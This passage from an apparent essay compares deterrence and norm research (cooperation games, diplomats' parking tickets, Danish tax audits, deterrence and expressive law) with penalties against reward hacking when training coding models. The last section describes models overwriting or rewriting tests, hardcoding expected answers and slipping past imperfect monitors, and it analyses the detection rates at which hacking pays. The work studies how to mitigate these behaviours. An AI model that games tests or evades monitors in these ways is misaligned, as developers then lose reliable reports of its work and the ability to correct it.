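A 2016 experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found the reverse, using repeated games instead of fines. Participants first played prisoner's dilemmas, in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both earn more if they cooperate. The games usually lasted many rounds in one group and usually ended quickly in the other, so cooperation was worthwhile only in the first group. For example, cooperating might cost you 1 unit and give your partner 4. With a seven in eight chance of another round each time, you can expect seven more rounds on average, so defecting now could lose you a partner who would have given you 4 units in each of them. With a one in eight chance, you can expect only about a seventh of a round, so you have almost nothing to lose by defecting.

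Everyone then played a set of new games once each with anonymous partners, so nobody had future cooperation to protect. Participants from the long games were more generous and trusting than those from the short ones, and more willing to punish selfishness. The difference was greatest among people who tended to rely on rules of thumb. Peysakhovich and Rand interpret this as a habit of cooperating that people carried into situations where it no longer benefited them. The result seems to pass the novelty test, but the study compared two kinds of experience, so some of the gap could have come from short games making people more selfish than they were when they arrived.

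In a 2021 study of spillovers, Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber had groups play two identical public goods games, with an institution enforcing contributions in only one. The researchers imposed the institution on some groups and let others vote on it. Contributions also rose in the game without enforcement, by up to 30 to 40% of the rise in the game with it. The institution also changed what participants believed about the others. Enforcement was still in place in one game while people played the other, so the result shows that a rule can affect behaviour it doesn't cover, but not that the effect would survive the rule's removal.

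### Why some effects last and others don't

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. In Zurich, contributions after punishment ended were far below their level under punishment, but close to those of players who had never faced it. Mulder's participants cooperated less than people who had never faced a sanction, while Engl's cooperated more than groups without an institution.

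The remaining difference probably comes mostly from what people concluded about each other. A fine gives everyone an obvious selfish reason to comply, which makes compliance poor evidence of goodwill. Partners in the long repeated games also had a selfish reason to cooperate, but there was no rule against defection and no fine for it, so players could more easily take repeated cooperation as kindness. In Engl's experiment, participants saw members of their own group contribute in one game while deciding what to do in the other. If that raised their expectations more than the enforcement lowered their trust, they had reason to contribute in both.

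People also respond to being told that a rule has ended. The Zurich players heard that a new experiment was starting without the punishment stage, and they adjusted at once. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants had no penalty that could be withdrawn. Only the game changed, and those who acted on habit may not have considered whether cooperating still made sense. This would explain why rules of thumb mattered in their study. It also suggests that such an effect is more likely to last when the end of the incentive is hard to notice.

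These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differ in several ways at once. A better test would use the same game throughout, vary whether a fine or the prospect of future rounds supports cooperation, and vary whether participants learn that this incentive has ended. It would also bring participants back later, because all of these spillovers appeared within a single laboratory session, whereas Freedman's boys still mostly left the robot alone after six weeks.

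Even a lasting spillover wouldn't necessarily show that people had internalized a norm. Someone who contributes in a new game because she expects others to contribute may stop once she meets a few free riders, as Fischbacher and Gächter's conditional cooperators do. To distinguish her from someone who follows the rule for its own sake, an experimenter would have to put each of them in a group where nobody else cooperates.

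## Diplomats' parking tickets and audited taxpayers

Diplomats in New York faced something close to that test. Until late 2002, staff of the missions to the United Nations could ignore parking fines because diplomatic immunity protected them and their families from any legal consequence. Many did, so diplomats who parked legally had no penalty to fear and often saw others park illegally. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the city's records to see who parked legally anyway.

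The city kept writing tickets although it couldn't make these drivers pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, totaling over $18 million. About 43% of the offences were stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, which usually meant blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance. Another 7% were parking at a fire hydrant.

The expected fine was zero, so Becker's condition implies that every diplomat should have parked wherever it suited them. In fact countries differed enormously:

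| Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Countries with many tickets also tended to score badly on an index of corruption, which combines the opinions of experts and investors. The raw correlation is only 0.18. Kuwait had the worst parking record but a fairly good corruption score, and some tiny missions had no tickets at all, perhaps because each mission gets two legal spaces. Fisman and Miguel therefore allowed for the number of diplomats at each mission. In their basic model, a country's expected number of unpaid tickets is proportional to

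exp(0.48 · *C* − 4.41 · *E*),

where *C* is the country's corruption score, and *E* is 0 before enforcement and 1 after it. Nigeria's score is about 1.0 and Norway's is −2.35, so a mission with Norway's score would have about 80% fewer tickets than one of the same size with Nigeria's. The link survived when they allowed for national income and region. It also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, which are unlikely to have had much to do with work.

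In the autumn of 2002, the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and it used that power on 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid tickets fell by over 98%. The sanction applied only to unpaid tickets, so diplomats could in principle have kept parking illegally and started paying. But when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well, their estimate still implied a fall of more than 96%.

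Norwegian diplomats parked legally, or at least paid their tickets, even when they faced no penalty for ignoring the rules, so New York's penalties can't have been the reason. They had brought the habit with them from abroad. Kuwaiti diplomats changed their behavior almost overnight once they could lose their plates, though their view of double-parking is unlikely to have changed as quickly. So the records show some diplomats following a norm with no penalty to enforce it and others calculating whether they would be punished. The penalty cut tickets by a similar proportion for every country, so the differences between countries remained, and tickets were about as strongly linked to corruption in diplomats' home countries as before.

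Diplomats who obeyed the parking rules may have been avoiding a scandal at home, a penalty New York doesn't control, rather than following a norm of their own. But Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found just 25 stories about diplomats and parking in New York, nearly all of them about the general problem. A former city official also told them that missions rarely if ever punished staff over tickets, though ambassadors may still have quietly disapproved of staff who got them.

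The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more parking tickets they left unpaid. The proportional rise was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel put the average rise at 8.4% for each extra month, but their table measures time in logarithms, which would mean a rise of only about 23% between the first month and the twelfth. The difference between countries was also no longer statistically significant when they tracked individual diplomats over time. Still, the overall rise suggests that people can bring a norm to a new place and gradually lose it once they learn that nothing happens to those who break it.

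The records end in 2005, while enforcement was still in place, so they don't show whether parking legally had become a habit for diplomats after three years.

### Income that the tax office already knows about

The diplomats' honesty varied by country, while Danish taxpayers were more honest on some lines of the tax return than on others. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them of an audit.

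Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the taxpayer's. The authority learns of other income, such as small-business earnings, only if the taxpayer declares it. An earlier working paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that somebody else reported and 37% for self-reported income. A later version put the second figure at 41.6%.

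About 95% of all income was reported by third parties such as employers, which made it hard to hide, so the overall evasion rate was roughly 2%. Kleven and colleagues concluded that evasion was low mainly because most people were unable to cheat successfully, not because they were unwilling to. The low rate alone is therefore not good evidence that Danes are very honest.

Suppose a teacher earns 300,000 kroner from a school and 20,000 from private lessons, and pays 40% tax. Hiding the lesson income saves her 8,000 kroner. If an audit would cost her the tax plus an equal fine, and the chance of an audit is 5%, her expected cost is 800 kroner, so Becker's offender would hide the income. Hiding 20,000 kroner of her wages would also save 8,000, but the school has already reported them, so she would almost certainly pay the full 16,000. In this invented example, the same person, with the same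 values, could report her wages honestly and hide her lesson income. A language model might likewise learn to behave well only where an imperfect monitor checks.

The calculation implies that the teacher should declare none of her lessons, but people declared about 60% of the income that nobody else reported. Perhaps many of them thought it wrong to cheat, or overestimated their chance of an audit. Some income may also have been easier to trace than her lessons. Both evasion rates are probably too low, because auditors can't find everything, and wages that an employer paid in cash and never reported would be especially hard to spot.

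The letters changed only the expected chance of detection. Some told people that the authority would certainly audit their next return, and others that there was a 50% chance. People who received a letter declared more self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated chance was higher.

Taxpayers audited the year before also declared more self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues think this is because the audit raised people's estimate of the chance of another one, not because it taught them civic duty. If they are right, the increase should fade after several years without an audit. The experiment covered only two tax years, too short a period to test this.

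### Certainty against severity

The Danish letters show that the chance of detection matters, but they don't compare its effect with that of the size of the fine. Criminologists have argued about that comparison since the eighteenth century, when Cesare Beccaria claimed that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one. Nagin's *Deterrence*, restating the conclusion of his 2013 review, narrows that claim to the certainty of apprehension. There is little evidence on whether making prison more certain for people already arrested deters crime.

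Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, where about 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. The police roughly doubled their patrols at some of these hot spots and not at others. Total crime calls fell by 6% to 13% where patrols increased.

A review of nine evaluations of this sort of policing found no evidence that offenders moved to nearby streets to any great extent, which would have been a kind of concealment. In some places, crime fell in the surrounding streets too.

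An older, less tidy example comes from Denmark, where the German occupiers arrested the whole police force in September 1944. Street crimes such as robbery, which depend on whether a policeman is in sight, rose sharply, while fraud rose less. As with the tax returns, people responded most where the chance of detection had changed most.

The evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is weaker. Richmond, Virginia, sent people with criminal records who committed gun crimes to the federal courts, where sentences were far longer, and researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offenders face adult courts and heavier punishment from the age of 18, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that birthday. In a national survey, young American men thought the chance of jail for stealing a car was 5.2 percentage points higher when they reached the age of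 majority, but they didn't report committing noticeably fewer crimes.

California's "three strikes" law is the exception in Nagin's review. People with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. They were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. This effect was larger than that of the patrols, but it took a far larger change in the penalty, and the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than it was worth.

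Part of the reason may be that people care less about the distant future. If each year in prison feels 10% less bad to someone than the year before it, because it is further away, then adding five years to a 20-year sentence makes it 25% longer but only about 6% worse in his eyes. A 25% higher chance of getting the 20-year sentence makes the expected punishment 25% worse. Nagin's own explanation is that arrest itself brings penalties, such as losing a job or the contempt of friends, whatever the sentence.

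Some economists disagree, and the best evidence on their side comes from Italy. In 2006 the government released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending largely on when they had gone to prison. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each extra month left on the old sentence reduced the probability of reoffending by about 1.3%, so a more severe penalty did deter people who had reason to know exactly what it would be.

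I think *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Department of Justice's research agency, NIJ, goes too far when it calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Most studies of severity measure the effect of making a long sentence longer, so they don't show that the first unit of punishment has no effect. Nagin makes the same point with an experiment on people who owed court fines, many of whom paid when threatened with a short but nearly certain jail term. A penalty that is certain still has to be unpleasant enough to deter people, as losing a licence plate was in New York.

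Nagin and his colleagues found that going to prison leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it, compared with punishments such as probation. The audited Danes did improve, perhaps because an audit teaches people that somebody checks and, unlike prison, doesn't cut them off from work and family.

### Obeying because the authority has a right to be obeyed

The psychologist Tom Tyler thinks this debate concentrates on the wrong motive. In 1984 he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and illegal parking, and about half of them again a year later. In his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, he reported that people who thought the police and courts were legitimate, and felt obliged to obey them, said they broke the law less. This held after he allowed for how likely they thought punishment was, which had rather little effect on compliance.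 People's own sense of right and wrong mattered even more than legitimacy. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended mostly on whether they had been treated fairly, and less on whether they got the result they wanted.

Tyler's view differs from the idea of an internalized norm. A driver who accepts the city's right to set parking rules will obey a rule she thinks is silly, obey it at night with nobody watching, and obey next year's new rule. On all three tests used here, she looks like someone who has adopted the rule as her own. To tell the two drivers apart, one would have to see whether they keep following the rule after the city abolishes it or loses their respect.

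The Chicago evidence is self-reported, and people who trust the police may be reluctant to admit an offence to an interviewer. Someone who speeds every day also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't deserve much respect, just as the pupils who cheated in Judson Mills's contest became more lenient about cheating. The second round of interviews helps with this problem, but it can't fully separate cause from effect.

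After allowing for income, corruption and other differences, Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets as others, which gives some support to Tyler's view. They suggest that goodwill towards the host country held those diplomats back. But goodwill isn't quite the same as legitimacy, and a government that depends on aid may also tell its staff not to annoy the donor.

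*Why People Obey the Law* (2002), a laboratory experiment that shares its title with Tyler's book, used a public goods game like the ones in Zurich. Severe sanctions stopped free riding almost completely. Mild sanctions, too weak to make free riding unprofitable, also reduced it if the players had accepted them in a referendum. The researchers attribute this to the players' expectations rather than to any legitimacy the vote might have given the rule. Voting for the rule led players to expect others to cooperate, and people tended to obey when they expected many others to, which is the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and Gächter described.

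### What a law announces

Perhaps a law, like a vote, can change behaviour by changing what people expect of each other, whatever its penalty. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law. Cass Sunstein argued that a law can shift social norms by signalling which acts are acceptable. A common example is the rule in Berkeley, California, that owners must clean up after their dogs. Hardly anybody enforced it, but many owners apparently complied.

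Richard McAdams made the idea more precise. He argued that people care what others think of them but don't always know what that is, and a new law gives them evidence. When people just want to do what everyone else does, such as when choosing a side of the road, a law also helps them settle on the same choice. On this account, a law can work without changing anyone's values. An owner may pick up after her dog only because she now expects her neighbours to disapprove if she doesn't.

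The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model in which lawmakers know more than individual citizens about what the community values. Any penalty they choose changes people's incentives, but people also learn something about each other from it, which can weaken the deterrent. A huge fine for littering may suggest that most people litter, which makes littering feel less shameful. Lawmakers may therefore do better with a weaker penalty than the damage alone would justify. On Gneezy and Rustichini's information account, parents also learned something from the Haifa fine, but about the daycare owner rather than the other parents.

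These theories are hard to test because most new laws bring both a message and a penalty large enough to matter. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law*, studied a case where the penalty was tiny. In 1951, five Swiss cantons (states) required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually less than a dollar. Four later abolished the duty, at different times, and Schaffhausen kept it. Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections between 1951 and 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons and the general decline in voting.

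Abolishing the fine reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on how Funk weighted the cantons. The fine was less than a dollar, which seems far too small to explain that drop. Funk supported this argument with a second reform, the introduction of postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls. If people were weighing money and effort, postal voting should have mattered more than the fine, but it had no significant effect on turnout. A journal version with the same title, Funk (2007), reports both findings.

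The reduction in turnout ranged from 5% to nearly 20% in Aargau, St. Gallen and Thurgau, but there was no significant effect in Zurich. Turnout in Zurich had already been falling faster than elsewhere, so the canton may have dropped the duty to vote because people were ignoring it. St. Gallen and Thurgau introduced postal voting when they abolished the duty, which leaves only Aargau as a reasonably clean case. Funk admits that four changes of law are limited evidence.

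The cantons also abolished the fine and the duty together. In Haifa, lateness did not change when the owners cancelled the fine, but they had never told parents that they were now welcome to come late. Abolishing the duty to vote comes closer to telling citizens that they are welcome not to vote. A place that introduced a duty without a fine would help separate the two effects.

Two such places give conflicting evidence. The Swiss canton of Ticino changed its voting law in 1924 without any punishment for staying at home, and turnout didn't respond. Turnout did respond in Vaud, which in 1920 had set a charge of 2 francs for not voting, more than a metalworker's average hourly wage. But when the Indian state of Karnataka made voting in village council elections compulsory in 2015 and deliberately didn't enforce the law, turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to ScienceBlog's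 *Unenforced Voting Laws Can Still Boost Turnout*. Shane Singh, one of the researchers, takes this as support for the expressive theory. It may be, but some villagers may not have known that they wouldn't be punished for not voting.

Another eight Swiss cantons had a duty to vote in 1951 but no fine. Funk left them out, reasoning that citizens might have forgotten a duty that nobody enforced. In the cantons she studied, a bill for even a small fine would have reminded non-voters of the duty. If the fine worked this way, its regular arrival mattered much more than its size.

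## Penalising test tampering while training coding models

The Swiss fine may have worked as a reminder, but a training-time penalty affects a language model only by lowering a number in the calculation that updates it. This section therefore starts with how that lower number changes the model.

### How a deduction changes the model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together determine the probability π(*y* | *x*) of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*. Policy-gradient training samples some answers, scores them, and for each one changes the parameters by

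step size × *A* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*).

The last factor is a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. *A* is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward of comparable answers. The update makes the answer more probable if *A* is positive and less probable if *A* is negative. Most of the experiments below use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

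Suppose a model answers one coding problem four times. One solution is right and earns 1. Two honest attempts fail and earn 0. The fourth is wrong but passes by overwriting the tests, so it also earns 1. The advantages depend on what the developer does about the hack:

| Treatment of the hack | Right solution | Each honest failure | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so it earns 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
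| Deduction of 1, so it earns 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Deduction of 2, so it earns −1 | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Discarded | +0.67 | −0.33 | no effect |

With no penalty, training reinforces the hack as much as the correct solution. Deducting 1 gives the hack the same reward as an honest failure, and a larger deduction makes it the only answer that training discourages. GRPO usually divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes their sizes but not their signs.

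If we sort answers into just hacks and honest attempts, the average push towards hacking is roughly proportional to

*s*(1 − *s*) · (*R*<sub>hack</sub> − *R*<sub>honest</sub>),

where *s* is the current share of hacks and the two *R*s are average rewards. The difference in rewards sets the direction of the push, and *s* affects its speed. When one answer in a thousand is a hack, *s*(1 − *s*) is about 0.001. When one in five is, it is 0.16, and the push is 160 times stronger. Hacking can therefore stay almost invisible for a long time and then take over quickly. Training also can't discourage a hack that the model never tries.

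### The break-even detection rate

Let an undetected hack earn 1 and a detected one −*f*, and let *p* be the probability of detection. A hack then earns an average of (1 − *p*) − *pf*. If honest attempts earn *r* on average, training reinforces hacking as long as

*p* < (1 − *r*) / (1 + *f*).

With *r* at 0.3 and *f* at 1, the break-even rate is 0.7 / 2, or 35%. A hack earns 0.4 on average and becomes more common if the monitor catches 30% of hacks, but earns 0.2 and becomes rarer if it catches 40%.

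This is Becker's condition again, with honest work as the alternative to the offence. A heavier penalty can make up for a weak monitor. To deter hacking, the monitor has to catch 70% of hacks when the penalty *f* is 0, but only 10% when *f* is 6. However, Wang and colleagues' audited models did better with frequent small fines than with rare large ones.

A heavy penalty is less attractive if the monitor also flags honest work. Suppose it wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, and those attempts also receive −*f*. With *f* at 1, the average reward for honest attempts falls from 0.3 to 0.17, and the break-even rate rises from 35% to about 42%. With *f* at 6, the honest average falls to −0.33, and the break-even rate rises from 10% to 19%.

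The formula also implies that hacking should be worse when problems are hard, because *r* is then low. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found this with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which could rewrite the tests for medium and hard programming problems. Both models tampered from the start, but so clumsily that it rarely earned a reward. They then mostly wrote honest solutions for about 15 training steps. Few of those solutions worked, and the models went back to tampering, this time successfully.

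When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and both models returned to tampering sooner when the limit was lower. A developer can therefore reduce tampering without changing the penalty by setting problems that the model has a fair chance of solving.

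### A loophole in programming puzzles

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared several penalties in the same kind of environment. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A function called run_tests() graded each answer, but a model could exploit a loophole by replacing it with its own function of the same name. The prompt mentioned the function but not the loophole.

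An answer counted as a hack only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. With the loophole open and no intervention, the model found it in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in 79% of their answers to new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still overwrote the tests.

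The researchers then added monitors. One was perfect, because it ran the real tests. They made worse versions of it by flipping some of its verdicts at random. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a fourth was a separate language model acting as judge. When a monitor flagged an answer, the researchers either deducted as much as a correct solution earned or discarded the answer so that it had no influence on the update. After 200 steps they tested each model with the loophole open:

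| Training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| No loophole | about 0% |
| Loophole, no intervention | 79% |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | about 0% |
| Perfect monitor, flagged answers discarded | 0.9% |
| Monitor right 90% of the time, penalty | 15% |
| Probe, right 80% of the time, penalty | 0% |

The 15% is an average over three runs, and the model learned to hack in only one of them. A correct solution earned 3 points and well-formed code another 0.5. A caught hack lost 3 points, leaving 0.5, while an undetected one earned 3.5. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, a hack earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A 4-point deduction would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1.

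The average reward for honest attempts depends on how many succeed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, puts it at about 1.25 when the model solves 35% of problems. That is 0.5 for the code, plus 35% of 3 for correct solutions, minus 10% of 3 for false alarms. So honest attempts earned more on average, but hacking earned more on any problem the model couldn't solve. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so training could reinforce hacking on the hard problems and honest work on the easy ones. The result would look like calculated compliance, even though the model hadn't weighed the rewards against the penalties.

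The formula predicted that hacking would spread when the penalty relied on a monitor that was right only 70% of the time, but none of those runs ended up with much hacking. Perhaps the model rarely tried the hack early enough for it to spread. With only three runs per condition, the result could also be due to chance.

### Penalising, discarding and the cost to honest work

Discarding flagged answers worked slightly less well than penalising them, even with a perfect monitor. This is probably because the monitor didn't flag correct answers that also overwrote the tests, so those answers earned full reward and reinforced the overwriting. A penalty discourages the flagged hack and similar behaviour, whereas discarding the answer only avoids rewarding it. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded flagged answers and in one of the runs that penalised them.

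When the monitor made mistakes, penalising flagged solutions harmed honest learning more than discarding them did. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so if the monitor wrongly flags a good solution, a penalty trains the model away from all the code in it, while discarding the solution only wastes an example. At the same monitor accuracy, the solve rate of models trained with penalties was about 2.3 percentage points lower than that of models trained with discarding. With a perfect monitor, both methods did better than training without a loophole, which surprised the researchers and remained unexplained.

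The ICLR 2026 paper on this work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical chat environment in which the model earned partial reward for agreeing with patients who were wrong. In both the medical and coding environments, the best interventions roughly matched training without a loophole, but results varied a lot between runs.

The follow-up used ten runs per condition, and its results were worse. With an ordinary probe or judge and a simple penalty, most runs still ended in hacking, and the models were far worse at programming than those trained without a loophole. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate. The break-even formula treats *p* as fixed, which is reasonable when errors are random, but a real monitor misses some kinds of hack more than others, and training can favour the kinds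 it misses. OpenAI researchers (Baker and colleagues, March 2025) had already found that penalising visible intent to cheat can hide the intent without ending the cheating.

Monitors that the researchers designed around these findings worked better. In the medical chat and in a third environment, where the model wrote biographies and could earn points by inventing facts, some of these monitors reduced hacking to its level before training.

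### What a rate of zero can mean

In the 2025 benchmark, the models trained with a perfect monitor hacked about 0% of the time when tested without any monitor. In one sense they passed the removal test, because the penalty no longer applied. But the original model, which had never been penalised, also almost never hacked. The penalty applied from the first training step, when hacks were extremely rare, so it may only have stopped the model from learning to hack.

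A better test, which the benchmark didn't include, would start with a model that already hacks, penalise it until it stops, and then continue training with the loophole open and the penalty switched off. The penalty would have removed the habit if hacking came back as slowly as it first appeared, but only suppressed it if hacking came back within a few steps.

The test for novelty was also weak. The researchers used new problems and gave the test function one of ten similar names, to check that the model hadn't merely memorised the name run_tests(), but the loophole was otherwise the same. The perfect monitor penalised only wrong answers that passed, so at most it taught the model not to pass by tampering, rather than the broader rule of leaving the tests alone.

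### Penalising a direction inside the model

Wu and Tang tried a penalty, which they call Advantage Modification, that doesn't need a list of hacks. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday matters, such as closing support tickets, in which one sentence took an illegitimate shortcut and the other did the job properly. They then averaged the difference between the model's internal activations for the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut" direction. During training, they measured how strongly the activations for each attempt pointed in that direction and reduced the reward of attempts that scored above the average for their group.

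The version that worked best multiplied the reward by 1 − *α*·σ(*z*). Here *z* is how many standard deviations the attempt's score lies above the group average, σ(*z*) rises with *z* from 0.5 towards 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A successful hack earned 3.5 points before the penalty. If *z* is 1, σ(*z*) is about 0.73. With *α* at 1, the hack still earns 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 that honest but wrong code usually earned. With *α* at 2, it earns −1.6. This probably explains why the method did little at 1, where Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time, and much more at 2.

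| | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with no intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Hacking with Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| Problems solved with no intervention | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Problems solved with Advantage Modification | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Problems solved after training without a loophole | 15.2% | 6.8% |

The models recovered most of their honest ability, though hacking remained common. The direction was drawn from sentences about everyday shortcuts, so it might discourage many kinds of cheating, but Wu and Tang measured hacking only with the loophole used in training. They also tried the models on two other coding benchmarks, but the models could not edit the tests there, so those results show only whether they could still program.

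### Countdown-Code and unfamiliar benchmarks

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a penalty carries over. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that checks the solution, and it hands back both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change the numbers or the check.

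Here the model had learned to cheat before anyone penalised it. Khalifa and colleagues first trained it on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% happened to be hacks. Reinforcement learning then amplified the hacking, and Qwen2.5-7B, the model they used to test remedies, ended up hacking over 96% of the time.

They next deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points from the reward of 1 for every hack. They could detect every hack because cheating required changing the files, which a simple comparison would reveal. All three penalties cut hacking to below 20% during training, larger ones cut it further, and honest success kept improving. But even with the largest penalty, a hack received 0.25 points and an honest failure received none, so cheating still got the highest reward on puzzles the model couldn't solve.

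The researchers then gave the models two benchmarks of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, with no penalty in force. They showed the models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest. On HumanEval, 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks when a model had been trained without a penalty, compared with 15% when it had been trained with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, the share fell from 14% to 3%.

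The new benchmarks used programming problems instead of arithmetic, and the cheating took a different form. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the check, while on the new benchmarks the models typically wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their solutions. A penalty for one kind of cheating had reduced another, which goes beyond a rule about a single file. But the task format was nearly identical, with the same two file names, the same request to return both files and the same statement that only passing the test would earn a reward. The change in situation was probably about as small as the one in Lepper's honesty experiment.

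The result also has two explanations. The penalty may have taught the model something general about cheating. Or it may only have made the model cheat less on the puzzles, leaving it with less of a habit to carry over to other tasks. Before any training, 3% of the model's passing HumanEval solutions were hacks. Training on the puzzles raised this to 38% without a penalty and to 15% with the largest penalty, still five times the original rate. To separate the two explanations, one could train another copy on the same puzzles with the checking file locked. If that copy hacked as rarely on HumanEval as the penalised one, the penalty would have added nothing to the effect of closing the loophole.

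The evidence also comes from a single model, and a language model judged which solutions were hacks. The judge's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human labels, with Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.60 and 0.81. That is enough agreement to trust a fall from 38% to 15%, but the exact size of the smaller rates is less reliable.

Khalifa and colleagues got their best result on the puzzles by removing the hacks from the worked examples before the first stage of training, without using a penalty. Hacking then stayed near zero, and honest success rose to about 78%, higher than with any other remedy. This required a reliable check of every example, but only once.

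### Other models and other prompts

Model families may also differ in how readily they generalise habits learned in training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers held back some types to see whether models trained on the others would use them. Qwen models hacked more on the held-back exploits only if the prompt explicitly told them to hack, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised the tendency much more readily. These results concern learning to hack, not penalties, but much of the evidence on penalties comes from Qwen models, and the effects of penalties may generalise differently in families where hacking generalises more easily.

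System cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests, can include hacking rates for much larger systems. These rates can't isolate the effect of penalties, because between one model and the next a company may also change the training data, the environments, the monitors and the model's size, and may fix loopholes as well as penalise their use. To measure that effect, a company would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the penalty, then test both on exploits that neither had encountered.

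Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, give one reason to vary the prompt in such a test. They trained Qwen3-4B with the loophole from the 2025 benchmark and no penalty, using a prompt that cast the model as a programmer. The trained model hacked in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under one that explicitly forbade hacking. Forbidding hacking in the prompt therefore did not reduce the hacking that training had reinforced, at least in this small model.

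### Penalties that follow the hacks

All the deductions so far required somebody to decide in advance what to penalise. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model make that decision during training. Their tasks were counselling and creative writing, where no program can check an answer and the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

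Every five training steps, the penalty-writing model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward seems to favour for no good reason. It can then add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and each match lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. The method drops any penalty that no answer triggers during a step.

Without the evolving penalties, the reward kept rising while quality on an outside benchmark fell. By the end of counselling training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With the penalties, the average counselling score near the end of training was 3.84 instead of 3.39, and the writing score was 60.8 instead of 56.0.

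Some habits disappeared within a few steps, and the method dropped their penalties. Others persisted at a low rate until the end of training, with the penalty still in force. Dropping a penalty is a small test of whether the habit stays away without it, because the reward model may still favour the habit. But the penalty-writing model can restore the penalty if the habit returns, so a low rate at the end could reflect either a lasting change or the prospect of another deduction.

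Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent a hack, because it acts only on habits that already appear in the model's answers. Another of their experiments suggests that this limitation matters. They used the habits they had found to make about 15,000 new examples for training the reward model not to favour them, then trained the counselling model again. Quality rose and fell as before, and the habits that emerged were mostly different ones. Correcting the known faults had not removed the pressure on the model to find others.

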